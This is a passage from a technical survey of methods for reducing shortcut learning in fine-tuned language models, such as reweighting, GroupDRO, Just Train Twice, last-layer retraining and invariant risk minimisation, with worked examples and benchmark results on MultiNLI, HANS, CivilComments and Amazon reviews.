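The MultiNLI counts show why this method works. Suppose there are only two labels, and the main model initially gives each a probability of 0.5 when the words overlap. Each example pushes the model's score for a label with a strength equal to the difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer. In plain fine-tuning, that difference starts at 0.5 for every pair. The pairs that support the shortcut therefore push towards "entailment" with a total strength of $2{,}158\times0.5=1{,}079$, while those that contradict it push the other way with only $261\times0.5\approx131$, so the model learns the shortcut.

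Suppose the main model is now trained with a biased classifier that gives "entailment" a probability of 0.892 whenever the words overlap, which matches the counts. Each supporting pair then pulls the main model toward using overlap by only 0.108, while each contradicting pair pulls it away by 0.892. Both totals come to about 233, so there is no net pull toward using overlap at the start.

| Training of BERT-base | HANS (%) | MultiNLI (%) |
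|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 62.40 | 84.24 |
| Product of experts | 67.92 | 82.97 |
| Product of experts with learned trust | 64.00 | 84.29 |
| Learned trust with a penalty | 66.15 | 83.97 |
| Reweighting | 69.19 | 83.54 |

Reweighting, the simplest method in the table, did best on HANS. It multiplies each example's loss by $1-b_y$, where $b_y$ is the biased classifier's probability for the correct label. In "learned trust", the main model learns how much weight to give the biased classifier on each example. A penalty keeps that weight from falling to zero, but Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the test set.

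The size of these gains is uncertain because results on HANS can vary a lot with the random seed. Clark and colleagues noticed high variance between their BERT runs.

They got a larger gain on SQuAD passages with distracting sentences added, using an older recurrent model. Product of experts raised its F1 from 42.5 to 47.2, and learned trust with the penalty raised it to 51.8. Scores on ordinary SQuAD fell by 2.0 and 4.7 points, respectively. However, they had tailored the biased model to the way the distracting sentences were written, and with a less tailored version the gains shrank to 1.9 and 5.8 points. A firm facing an unfamiliar source would not have the knowledge needed for such tailoring.

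The method also assumes that the shortcut and the remaining evidence are independent given the label, which may not hold. Clark and colleagues deliberately violated this assumption by adding one token that usually revealed the label and a second that showed when the first was unreliable. When the first token was unreliable, the main model gave the label that token suggested an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give 33%. The main model had learned to offset the biased classifier's output, which was absent at test time. Learning how much to trust the biased classifier brought the figure to 34.5%.

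Someone still has to identify word overlap as a shortcut before building a classifier for it. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) removes this step by using a weak learner as the biased model, on the theory that a weak model will pick up shortcuts first. The weak learner did rely heavily on word overlap, and training the main model against it improved accuracy on the HANS pairs that contradict the shortcut but slightly lowered accuracy on MultiNLI. A weak learner may also pick up useful evidence, which weakens the main model's training signal for that evidence.

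### An example with four groups

The other methods in this section divide the training data into groups, usually one for each combination of label and shortcut. Suppose the firm sets aside its neutral reviews and sorts 10,000 others by label and by whether they mention a refund. The accuracies below are invented.

| Group | Reviews | Accuracy (%) | Weight in average loss | Weight after balancing |
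|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, no refund | 6,800 | 97 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Positive, refund | 200 | 52 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Negative, refund | 1,800 | 98 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Negative, no refund | 1,200 | 85 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

Average accuracy is 94.8%, but the model is right on only 52% of texts from happy customers who mention a refund, little better than chance. This is the worst-group accuracy, the lowest figure in the accuracy column. If the two positive groups each grew to 30% of the texts and the two negative groups made up 20% each, average accuracy would fall to 81.3%. No mix of these four groups could bring it below 52%, provided that accuracy within each group stayed the same. A high worst-group accuracy therefore protects against changes in the mix, but accuracy within each group may also be lower on tweets.

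The gradient of the average loss is the sum of the groups' gradients, each multiplied by the group's share of the data:

$$\nabla\hat R=\sum_g\frac{n_g}{n}\nabla L_g.$$

Suppose a simplified model sees only whether a review contains "refund", and let $p$ be the probability of "negative" that it gives to reviews with the word. The gradient for the weight on "refund" is $0.02p-0.18(1-p)$, which reaches zero at $p=0.9$, so the model learns to treat the word as strong evidence of a negative review. After balancing, the gradient is $0.25p-0.25(1-p)$. This equals 0.2 at $p=0.9$, so training lowers the weight until $p=0.5$ and the word no longer affects the prediction.

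### GroupDRO and early stopping

Balancing gives every group the same weight, even a group that the model already handles well. GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, puts most of the weight on the group with the highest loss. In Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big).$$

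Jumping from one worst group to the next makes training unstable, so they adjust the weights $q_g$ gradually. In a simplified version that updates all groups at once,

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}},$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed. The model then takes a training step on the loss $\sum_g q_gL_g$. Suppose the four groups in the table have losses of 0.10, 0.70, 0.08 and 0.40, with $\eta=0.1$ and equal starting weights. If the losses stayed there for 50 updates, the weight on positive reviews that mention a refund would rise from 25% to 76%. In practice its loss would fall as the model learned, and weight would move to other groups.

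Sagawa and colleagues applied GroupDRO to BERT on MultiNLI, dividing the examples into six groups by their label (one of three) and whether the hypothesis contained a negation word. The smallest group, entailment with negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs. When BERT was trained to convergence, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy only slightly, to 66.4% from 65.7% with plain fine-tuning.

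This happens because a large network can memorise its training set. Both models classified at least 99% of the training pairs correctly in every group, so every group's training loss was close to zero. The average loss and the worst group's loss were therefore both near their minimum, and the choice of objective made no difference. The models still fail on new examples from the small groups because memorised answers don't apply to them.

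GroupDRO therefore needs something that prevents a perfect fit, so the model has to trade one group's loss against another's. For BERT, stopping after a few epochs was enough. GroupDRO then reached 77.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 66.0% for plain fine-tuning that was also stopped early. Its average accuracy was slightly lower, at 81.4% compared with 82.8%. A stronger penalty on large weights, which worked well for image networks, did not help BERT.

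### Just Train Twice

GroupDRO requires a group label for every training example. A program can check for negation words, but deciding whether a comment refers to somebody's religion may need a human reader. Just Train Twice, or JTT, avoids labelling the training set by using a model's own mistakes as a rough guide to the neglected groups. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe these steps:

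1. Fine-tune a model in the ordinary way for a small number of epochs.
2. Collect the set $E$ of training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second model, counting each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times:

$$J(\theta)=\lambda\sum_{i\in E}L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{i\notin E}L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big).$$

If the first model relies on the word "refund" to identify negative reviews, its set of mistakes, $E$, should include many positive reviews that mention a refund. Training the model for too long would make it memorise those reviews, leaving $E$ nearly empty.

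With BERT on MultiNLI, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 72.6% and lowered average accuracy from 82.4% to 78.6%. On CivilComments, where Liu and colleagues scored 16 overlapping groups, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to 69.3% and lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.1%. GroupDRO reached 69.9% worst-group accuracy on CivilComments but lowered average accuracy more than JTT did.

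The first model's mistakes are a much better guide to the worst group on CivilComments than on MultiNLI. On CivilComments, the worst group made up 0.9% of the training data and 7.8% of the mistakes. On MultiNLI, the worst group's share rose only from 1.0% to 2.2%, so nearly 98% of the examples that JTT emphasised came from other groups. Some of the mistakes are also mislabelled examples. This was a problem when Stacey and colleagues tried a JTT-inspired variant on GPT-4o-mini, which gave no average OOD gain, as the previous section described.

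JTT still needs group labels on a validation set to choose $\lambda$ and the length of the first training stage. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on bird photographs, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% when they chose these settings by average accuracy instead.

### Simple balancing

A developer who has group labels can draw the same number of examples from each group. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared this with GroupDRO and JTT in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. They always chose the settings and the stopping epoch by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. The table gives their BERT results with standard deviations over the five runs. "Resampling" draws examples from small groups more often, and "trimming" discards examples until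 every group, or every label, is as small as the smallest.

| Method | Group labels in training | MultiNLI worst group (%) | CivilComments worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | no | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
| JTT | no | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 |
| Resampling by label | no | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 |
| Trimming by label | no | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 |
| Resampling by group | yes | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 |
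| Trimming by group | yes | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 |
| GroupDRO | yes | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 |

On CivilComments, balancing the groups did as well as GroupDRO, and balancing the two labels did as well as JTT. JTT's gain on MultiNLI disappeared.

The row for trimming by label also shows how noisy these comparisons are. MultiNLI's three labels are almost equally common, so trimming removes only about 300 of 206,175 pairs and is practically the same as plain fine-tuning. Yet the scores for trimming and plain fine-tuning differ by 2.7 points, more than three times the standard error from the five runs. The difference is probably due to luck in the search for settings. A two-point gain on MultiNLI, such as that from resampling by group, is therefore hard to distinguish from no gain.

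GroupDRO's lead of more than 8 points on MultiNLI is too large for that explanation. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too drastic for this dataset. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so the model still has to learn most of the task from other evidence. Trimming by group keeps only about 9,100 pairs, or 4% of the data, whereas GroupDRO can give the small groups more weight without discarding data.

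Group labels mattered most for choosing settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for plain fine-tuning and 14.9 for GroupDRO, averaged over two text and two image datasets. On the same average, GroupDRO beat plain fine-tuning by 7.0 points. Researchers who choose their baseline's settings by average accuracy and their own method's by worst-group accuracy could therefore report a large gain from the selection rule alone.

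Resampling by label can fail badly without group labels for deciding when to stop training. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, trained BERT-base on CivilComments for longer than usual, with three seeds. Non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one, so resampling repeats each toxic comment about eight times as often as a non-toxic one. Worst-group accuracy fell during training until it was no better than without balancing, and giving toxic comments a larger weight in the loss had the same effect. The likely reason is that the model memorised the repeated examples.

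Trimming by label avoided this collapse, although it had done worst in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison. But it can leave too few examples of a small group within the larger class. If the firm discarded three-quarters of its positive reviews at random, only about 50 of the 200 that mention a refund would remain. On CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues got the best results by partly trimming the larger class and resampling to correct the remaining imbalance.

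### Retraining only the last layer

Plain fine-tuning may teach a network the right features and then give the shortcut too much weight in the output layer. If so, correcting that layer is enough. Let $h(x)$ be the network's internal representation of a text just before the output layer. The developer freezes everything that computes $h$, attaches a new layer with weights $W$, and fits it on held-out examples with equal weight for each of the $m$ groups:

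$$\min_W\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{g}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}L\big(Wh(x_i),y_i\big).$$

This version is called deep feature reweighting, or DFR. It needs group labels only on the held-out data, and fitting one linear layer takes little compute. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) tested DFR with BERT, as well as a version that balances only the class labels and uses no group labels. The figures are means over three runs.

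| Method | MultiNLI worst group (%) | CivilComments worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, balanced by label | 69.2 | 61.4 |
| Last layer, balanced by label | 64.7 | 80.4 |
| Last layer, balanced by group (DFR) | 70.8 | 81.8 |

A gain of 19 points on CivilComments without group labels looks large. LaBonte and colleagues also split the ordinary training set in two, fine-tuned on one part and retrained the last layer on the other. This beat full fine-tuning on all the data by up to 17 points on one of their four benchmarks. They called it a "free lunch" because both parts had the same group imbalance.

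Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, traced most of the benefit of last-layer retraining to a weak baseline. The full fine-tuning had used resampling by label, which collapses on CivilComments. Last-layer retraining did not collapse in the same way, so it largely repaired damage that another form of balancing would have avoided.

Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the fine-tuning data and the held-out data, with three seeds. Retraining the last layer gave clear gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the fine-tuning data. On CivilComments, the results of last-layer retraining closely followed those of full fine-tuning at the same ratio. On MultiNLI with its natural group proportions, plain fine-tuning beat every version of last-layer retraining.

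An early hypothesis was that the network maps each class's training examples to nearly identical representations, so fresh examples would help the last layer distinguish the classes. Measurements during training did not support this. Last-layer retraining seems to be a low-compute way to use balanced data, with little benefit of its own.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on last-layer retraining. It retrains the last layer of several saved checkpoints, then chooses among them, because a checkpoint that looks poor before retraining may be the best afterwards. Average worst-group accuracy rose to 87.0%, from 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same group labels. Only one of the real-world benchmarks contains text. The main comparison also takes the older methods' scores from their original papers, so unequal tuning could explain some of the gain.

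### What each method requires

| Method | Knowledge of the shortcut | Group labels on training data | Group labels on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | enough to build a biased model | no | no |
| Product of experts with a weak learner | none | no | no |
| GroupDRO, balancing by group | enough to define groups | yes | for choosing settings |
| JTT | enough to define groups | no | for choosing settings |
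| DFR | enough to define groups | no | for retraining and choosing settings |
| Last layer, balanced by label | none | no | no |

A firm that fine-tunes through a provider's interface usually cannot change the loss or freeze layers, which rules out product of experts, GroupDRO and last-layer retraining. It can still balance its data or upload the examples in $E$ several times.

### Whether removing one shortcut is enough

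Developers often hope that a model kept from using one shortcut will learn the task properly. All the methods above pursue this by giving more influence to minority examples, which are examples that go against a common shortcut. Stacey and colleagues take the term from 2020 work by Tu and colleagues. This approach can fail if minority examples are rare, or if another shortcut explains them.

Reweighting helped only a little in an experiment by Clark and colleagues, where few training examples contradicted the shortcut. They had added a token to each example that almost always ruled out one of the three NLI labels. The biased model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every training pair, so reweighting had hardly any minority examples to emphasise. Reweighting raised a recurrent model's accuracy on data with a random token from 68.1% to 70.4%. Product of experts reached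 77.3%, close to the 78.9% of a model trained without the shortcut.

Counterexamples to one shortcut can contain another, as they do in MultiNLI. Of the 261 training pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule, McCoy and colleagues found 133 with a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model can therefore fit about half of the counterexamples by learning that this pattern means contradiction. Methods that emphasise counterexamples would strengthen that rule along with the correct one. That rule fails on pairs such as "The waiter left, not the cook" and "The waiter left", where the premise entails the hypothesis. Stacey and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Ravichander and colleagues that training against one bias can increase a model's reliance on others.

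A good score on one shortcut test is also weak evidence of robustness to another shortcut. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) tested BERT-base on two NLI shortcuts, guessing from the hypothesis alone and relying on word overlap. The model was already fairly robust to the first, scoring within about 4 points of the estimated upper bound. It was more vulnerable to the second.

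Defining groups for every suspected shortcut soon becomes impractical. With three labels and $k$ shortcuts that are each present or absent, there are $3\times2^k$ groups. Ten shortcuts would give 3,072 groups, with an average of about 67 MultiNLI training pairs each, and many would be empty. The firm could reasonably use these methods for "refund" if it had seen the word cause errors on tweets. It should then check accuracy on tweets that do not mention refunds, where a new shortcut would show up.

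## Learning features that stay the same across domains

Training against a shortcut usually requires someone to identify it first. A developer whose training data come from several labelled domains can instead look for features that predict the label differently from one domain to another. Suppose the firm sells kitchenware and furniture. The word "refund" may signal a negative review more strongly in one category than in the other, while "lovely" and "useless" mean the same in both. A model that relies only on the stable features should do better on tweets, provided that those features are also stable on Twitter.

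The methods in this section differ in what they are meant to make equal across the training domains. Most act on the encoder, which produces the text representation that the output layer uses.

| Method | What should be equal in every domain |
|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | the distribution of representations |
| CORAL | the means and covariances of representations |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | the best output layer for the representation |
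| V-REx | the average loss |

### Matching the representations

Domain-adversarial training adds a small classifier that tries to guess a text's domain from its representation, and trains the encoder to make that guess harder. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) does this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier. For the firm, one training step would run as follows:

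1. The encoder turns a batch of kitchenware and furniture reviews into representations.
2. The output layer predicts the sentiment of each review, with loss $L_y$, and the domain classifier predicts its category, with loss $L_d$.
3. The output layer and the domain classifier each update their own weights to lower their own loss.
4. The reversal layer multiplies the domain classifier's gradient by $-\lambda$ before passing it back, so the encoder's weights $\theta_f$ move by

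$$\theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f-\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_f}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_f}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The minus sign inside the brackets makes the encoder raise the domain classifier's loss while it lowers the sentiment loss. If training succeeds and the two categories are equally common, the domain classifier ends up right about half the time. The developer then discards it. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the resulting features as both domain-invariant and useful for predicting the label.

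CORAL, short for correlation alignment, needs no second classifier. *Deep CORAL* (2016) applies it inside a neural network by penalising differences between the covariance matrices of two domains' representations. A covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. For representations with $d$ features and covariance matrices $C_A$ and $C_B$, *Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Domain Adaptation Techniques for Image Recognition* (2021) gives the penalty as

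$$L_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\lVert C_A-C_B\rVert_F^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries, divided by $4d^2$. Suppose there are two features, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8 in kitchenware reviews and 0.2 in furniture reviews. The two off-diagonal entries each differ by 0.6, so the penalty is $0.72/16=0.045$. Training minimises the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty. The version in WILDS also penalises differences between the means.

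Both methods were designed for a labelled source domain and an unlabelled target domain, but they also apply to several labelled training domains. In either case, they compare representations without using the labels, which causes a problem when label rates differ between domains, as shown below.

### Matching the relation to the label

IRM allows the representations to differ between domains as long as they have the same relation to the label. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for an encoder $h$ for which a single output layer $w$ is the best possible one in every domain. With $R_e$ as the average loss in domain $e$, the objective is

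$$\min_{h,\,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ h)\ \text{for every } e.$$

This is hard to solve because each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, which treats the whole network as a function $f$, multiplies its output by a number $w$ fixed at 1, and adds a penalty:

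$$\min_f\sum_e\left[R_e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_e(w f)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

The derivative is zero when scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not lower the loss in that domain. If stronger predictions would lower the loss on kitchenware reviews and weaker ones would lower it on furniture reviews, the model is using evidence whose strength varies between the two domains. The developer estimates the squared derivative by multiplying the derivatives from two separate batches, because squaring the derivative from one batch would add that batch's sampling noise to the penalty.

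V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation, compares the losses themselves. As *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains, it adds the variance of the domains' losses to the usual objective:

$$\min_f\sum_e R_e(f)+\beta\,\operatorname{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m).$$

Setting $\beta=0$ gives plain training, and a very large $\beta$ forces the losses to be equal.

### A shortcut that the penalties detect

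Suppose a simplified model takes two features of each review as input. The tone $t$ is $+1$ if the wording is favourable and $-1$ otherwise. The refund feature $r$ is $-1$ if the review mentions a refund and $+1$ otherwise. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and both labels are equally common. Tone matches the label in 75% of reviews for both kitchenware and furniture. The refund feature matches the label in 90% of kitchenware reviews and 80% of furniture reviews.

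With the loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, a rule that predicts $f=c\,r$ has the derivative $c^2-c\,\mathbb{E}[ry]$. The average of $ry$ is $0.9-0.1=0.8$ for kitchenware and $0.8-0.2=0.6$ for furniture. The best compromise is $c=0.7$, which is too low for kitchenware and too high for furniture.

| Rule | Loss, kitchenware | Loss, furniture | Total loss | Derivatives | IRM penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ |
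|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f=0.7\,r$ (refund) | 0.185 | 0.325 | 0.51 | −0.07 and +0.07 | 0.0098 |
| $f=0.5\,t$ (tone) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Plain training selects the refund rule because its total loss is lower. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 25, the IRM penalty outweighs that advantage, and IRM selects the tone rule. V-REx also selects the tone rule if $\beta$ is large enough, because the refund rule's losses differ between the categories.

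A real model can combine the two features. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, solved this case exactly, using the same percentages as a simplified version of Colored MNIST. The plainly trained model gives some weight to both features, but its yes-or-no predictions always follow the shortcut. The IRM model uses only the stable feature. In a new domain where the shortcut matches the label 10% of the time, the plainly trained model is wrong on 90% of examples and the IRM model on 25%.

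The example also suggests why IRM lost its advantage on Colored MNIST when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on held-out training data. The refund rule is right on 85% of the training reviews and the tone rule on 75%, so a developer who chooses $\lambda$ by training-domain accuracy will choose a value too small to remove the shortcut.

V-REx has its own weakness when some domains are harder than others. Suppose a fifth of the furniture reviews have no clear tone ($t=0$), and tone is as reliable as before in the rest. The tone rule's loss on furniture rises from 0.375 to 0.40. V-REx now penalises the rule even though the meaning of tone has not changed, whereas the IRM penalty stays at zero. Real product categories differ in difficulty, as the clothing reviews in WILDS showed.

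### Shortcuts that the penalties miss

Now suppose that the refund feature matches the label in 85% of reviews in both categories. The rule $f=0.7\,r$ is then the best rule of its kind in each category. Its total loss is still 0.51, but its IRM penalty and its variance in loss are both zero, so increasing the penalty weight doesn't make either method reject it. The same happens if the firm creates its "domains" by splitting one set of reviews at random. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that such subsets follow the same distribution, and that splitting on an arbitrary variable may create new spurious correlations or destroy the stable relation that the method needs.

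Two shortcuts can also vary across domains in ways that cancel out. Suppose the refund feature matches the label in 90% of kitchenware reviews and 80% of furniture reviews, as before, while an exclamation mark signals a positive review with 80% reliability in kitchenware and 90% in furniture. If the two signals err independently, they are right 97% of the time when they agree, and the label is equally likely to be positive or negative when they disagree. This holds in both categories, so the sum of the signals has the same relation to the label in each, and even the full version of IRM would keep it. On tweets where neither signal predicts the label, a model that relies on the sum would do no better than chance. A third product category in which both signals were weaker would expose the problem.

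Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a general version of this. They assumed that each text's features consist of a stable part and an unstable part with $d_e$ dimensions, that both parts follow normal distributions given the label, and that the model sees a linear mixture of them. With unlimited data from $E$ domains, IRM recovers the best stable predictor if $E>d_e$. If $E\le d_e$, its solution relies on unstable features, and a predictor that uses only unstable features can have a lower training loss than the best stable one. A firm with ten product categories could therefore remove at most nine unstable dimensions. BERT-base represents a text with 768 numbers, and nobody knows how many of those dimensions are unstable.

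Arjovsky and colleagues' linear theorem also requires many domains, but two were often enough in their experiments. The need for many domains may partly be a limitation of IRM. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, proved that a different algorithm needs only two domains under nearly the same assumptions, because it also compares how the features vary within each label. They could not apply it directly to complex data, so they applied it to the features of already trained networks. This improved worst-case accuracy on several real datasets, including one text dataset.

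Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that, with non-linear encoders, some predictors that nearly minimise the IRM objective behave almost exactly like the stable predictor on the training domains but like an ordinarily trained model on sufficiently different domains. If the shortcuts are reversed in those domains, accuracy falls almost to zero. The result also applies to alternatives such as V-REx. It proves that such predictors exist but not that training will find them, so these methods are not guaranteed to work on new domains, though they will not necessarily fail.

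Another problem with IRMv1 is that it checks only whether scaling all the predictions would help, so a model can pass while being too confident on some reviews and too cautious on others. Kamath and colleagues found an example in which the stable feature matches the label 90% of the time and the shortcut matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains. When the shortcut matched only 10% of the time at test, the loss was 0.18 for full IRM, 0.28 for plain training and 0.38 for the version that checks only scaling. All three models made the same yes-or-no predictions, so their losses differed only because of their confidence.

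### Different label rates

Matching representations across domains can do harm when the proportion of each label differs between domains. Suppose 80% of kitchenware reviews but only 50% of furniture reviews are positive, and training makes the two distributions of representations identical. The output layer then has to label the same share of reviews positive in both categories. If that share is 80%, at least 30% of the furniture reviews get the wrong label. Any other share causes errors on kitchenware reviews, and the two error rates always add up to at least 30 percentage points. If reviews that are 80% positive were matched to tweets that are 30% positive, a model that labeled every review correctly would mislabel at least half of the tweets.

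*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a lower bound on error for every method that learns domain-invariant representations. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) shows that if the features match perfectly and the source error is zero, the target error is at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the source and target label distributions, a measure of how far apart they are. When label rates differ between domains, matching the features more closely raises this minimum, so a domain classifier that does no better than chance may be a sign that the matching has harmed the model.

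IRM avoids this problem, but different label rates can also cause errors. In the example with equal label rates, a review with a favourable tone is positive 75% of the time. If 80% of a category's reviews are positive and tone matches each label as often as before, that figure rises to 92%. IRM then penalises tone, a good feature, because its relation to the label differs between categories. The firm can reduce both problems by balancing the labels within each training domain before it adds any penalty, though this does not correct for the label rate on Twitter.

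### Whether the features are the problem

All these methods assume that plain training produces the wrong features. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, tested that assumption on the DomainBed image datasets. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way on the training domains, froze its features, and refitted only the last linear layer on data from all domains, including separate examples from the test domain. Accuracy was about 10 to 15% higher than that of the best existing methods, which had no access to the test domain. It was usually close to the accuracy of a network trained end to end on all domains, though on a few domains it was about 5% lower.

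Ordinary fine-tuning must have made the features more useful, because refitting the last layer on pretrained features without fine-tuning did not work well. The result therefore can't be explained just by a large pretrained network having so many features that a linear layer can fit almost anything. The experiment shows that the features contained the information needed for the new domain, but not how to find the right output layer without data from that domain, which is the problem that IRM and the other methods are meant to solve.

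Rosenfeld and colleagues' own answer, DARE, keeps the fine-tuned features $z$ and adjusts them separately in each domain. With $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ as the mean and covariance of the features in domain $e$, the adjustment is

$$\tilde z=\Sigma_e^{-1/2}(z-\mu_e),$$

which gives every domain's features a mean of zero and the same spread in all directions. DARE then fits one output layer for all domains. At test time the new domain's mean and covariance are unknown, so DARE averages the covariance adjustments from the training domains. It also trains the output layer to give every label the same probability at each domain's average representation, so that leaving out the mean makes no difference. (This requirement seems awkward for a category in which most reviews are positive.) DARE did as well as or better than earlier methods on the same frozen features. Several of those methods also did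 better there than when they trained the whole network, and often beat plain training.

Hill and colleagues' results on last-layer retraining for text, described in the previous section, suggest a similar conclusion. In both cases, the benefit seems to come from data that resemble the test conditions more closely.

### Results on comments, reviews and code

Koh and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO on the text datasets in WILDS. For CivilComments and Amazon they used DistilBERT, which has about 66 million parameters. They tuned the penalty weights on a separate OOD validation set, which should have helped the methods more than tuning on training domains would. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five seeds for CivilComments.

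| Method | CivilComments, worst group (%) | CivilComments, average (%) | Amazon, 10th-percentile reviewer (%) | Amazon, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 56.0 | 92.2 | 53.8 | 71.9 |
| Balancing by label | 69.2 | 89.8 | 52.0 | 68.6 |
| Balancing by label and mention of Black identity | 66.2 | 89.2 | n/a | n/a |
| CORAL | 65.6 | 88.7 | 52.9 | 71.1 |
| IRM | 66.3 | 88.8 | 52.4 | 70.5 |
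| GroupDRO | 70.0 | 89.9 | 53.3 | 70.0 |

On CivilComments, the penalties in CORAL and IRM added no measurable gain. Both methods scored about 10 points higher than plain fine-tuning, but Koh and colleagues had built both on balanced sampling from four groups, defined by the label and by whether the comment mentions Black identity. Balancing those groups without any penalty gave 66.2%. Balancing only the two labels scored higher, and GroupDRO's further gain of 0.8 points is smaller than the variation between seeds.

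The experiment is a poor test of learning stable features because each of the four groups contains only toxic or only non-toxic comments, which made it almost impossible for the penalties to help. CORAL pushes the representations of toxic and non-toxic comments together, which removes the information that the classifier needs. IRM looks for one output layer that is best in every group, but the best one for a group of toxic comments always predicts "toxic". This probably explains why the search chose the smallest penalty weights for both methods.

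The Amazon experiment, whose domains are the 1,252 training reviewers, is a fairer test. Plain fine-tuning had the highest average and 10th-percentile accuracy on new reviewers. It also did best on new reviews by the training reviewers, averaging 74.7%, compared with 73.4% for CORAL and 72.9% for IRM. CORAL and IRM lost slightly less accuracy than plain fine-tuning when moving to new reviewers, but only because they started lower.

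A shortage of data within each domain is a more plausible explanation than a shortage of domains. The reviewers contributed an average of 196 training reviews each, and Kamath and colleagues describe IRM as extremely fragile to sampling. With so few reviews, a stable feature can appear to vary from one reviewer to the next. A shortage of domains is an unlikely explanation because there were more reviewers than the 768 dimensions of DistilBERT's representation.

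Code completion gave a similar result. Koh and colleagues report that plain fine-tuning correctly predicted 67.9% of class and method names in Py150's unfamiliar repositories, compared with 65.9% for CORAL and GroupDRO and 64.3% for IRM. These differences are many times larger than the variation between seeds.

Experiments on data other than text suggest when these methods might help. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, found no consistent advantage over plain training on chest X-rays from several hospitals. On intensive-care records, some methods did slightly better, but only after the researchers added a strong artificial shortcut whose reliability differed between hospitals. This setup resembles the refund example.

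The evidence on domain-adversarial training of transformers is mixed. Wright and Augenstein (2020) found that it changed the models' representations but had little effect on their performance. *Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021) cites 2020 work by Vernikos and colleagues in which a domain-adversarial penalty improved performance on unseen domains.

### A positive result for language modelling

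Peyrard and colleagues got better results by training for invariance in a different way. They continued the pretraining of DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which learn to fill in hidden words, and gave the model one output layer, or head, for each training domain. The model averages the scores from all the heads to make each prediction. Training cycles through the domains one batch at a time, and each batch updates only the shared encoder and the head for its domain. The method comes from a game-theoretic version of IRM, in which training converges to a combined output layer that is optimal for every domain.

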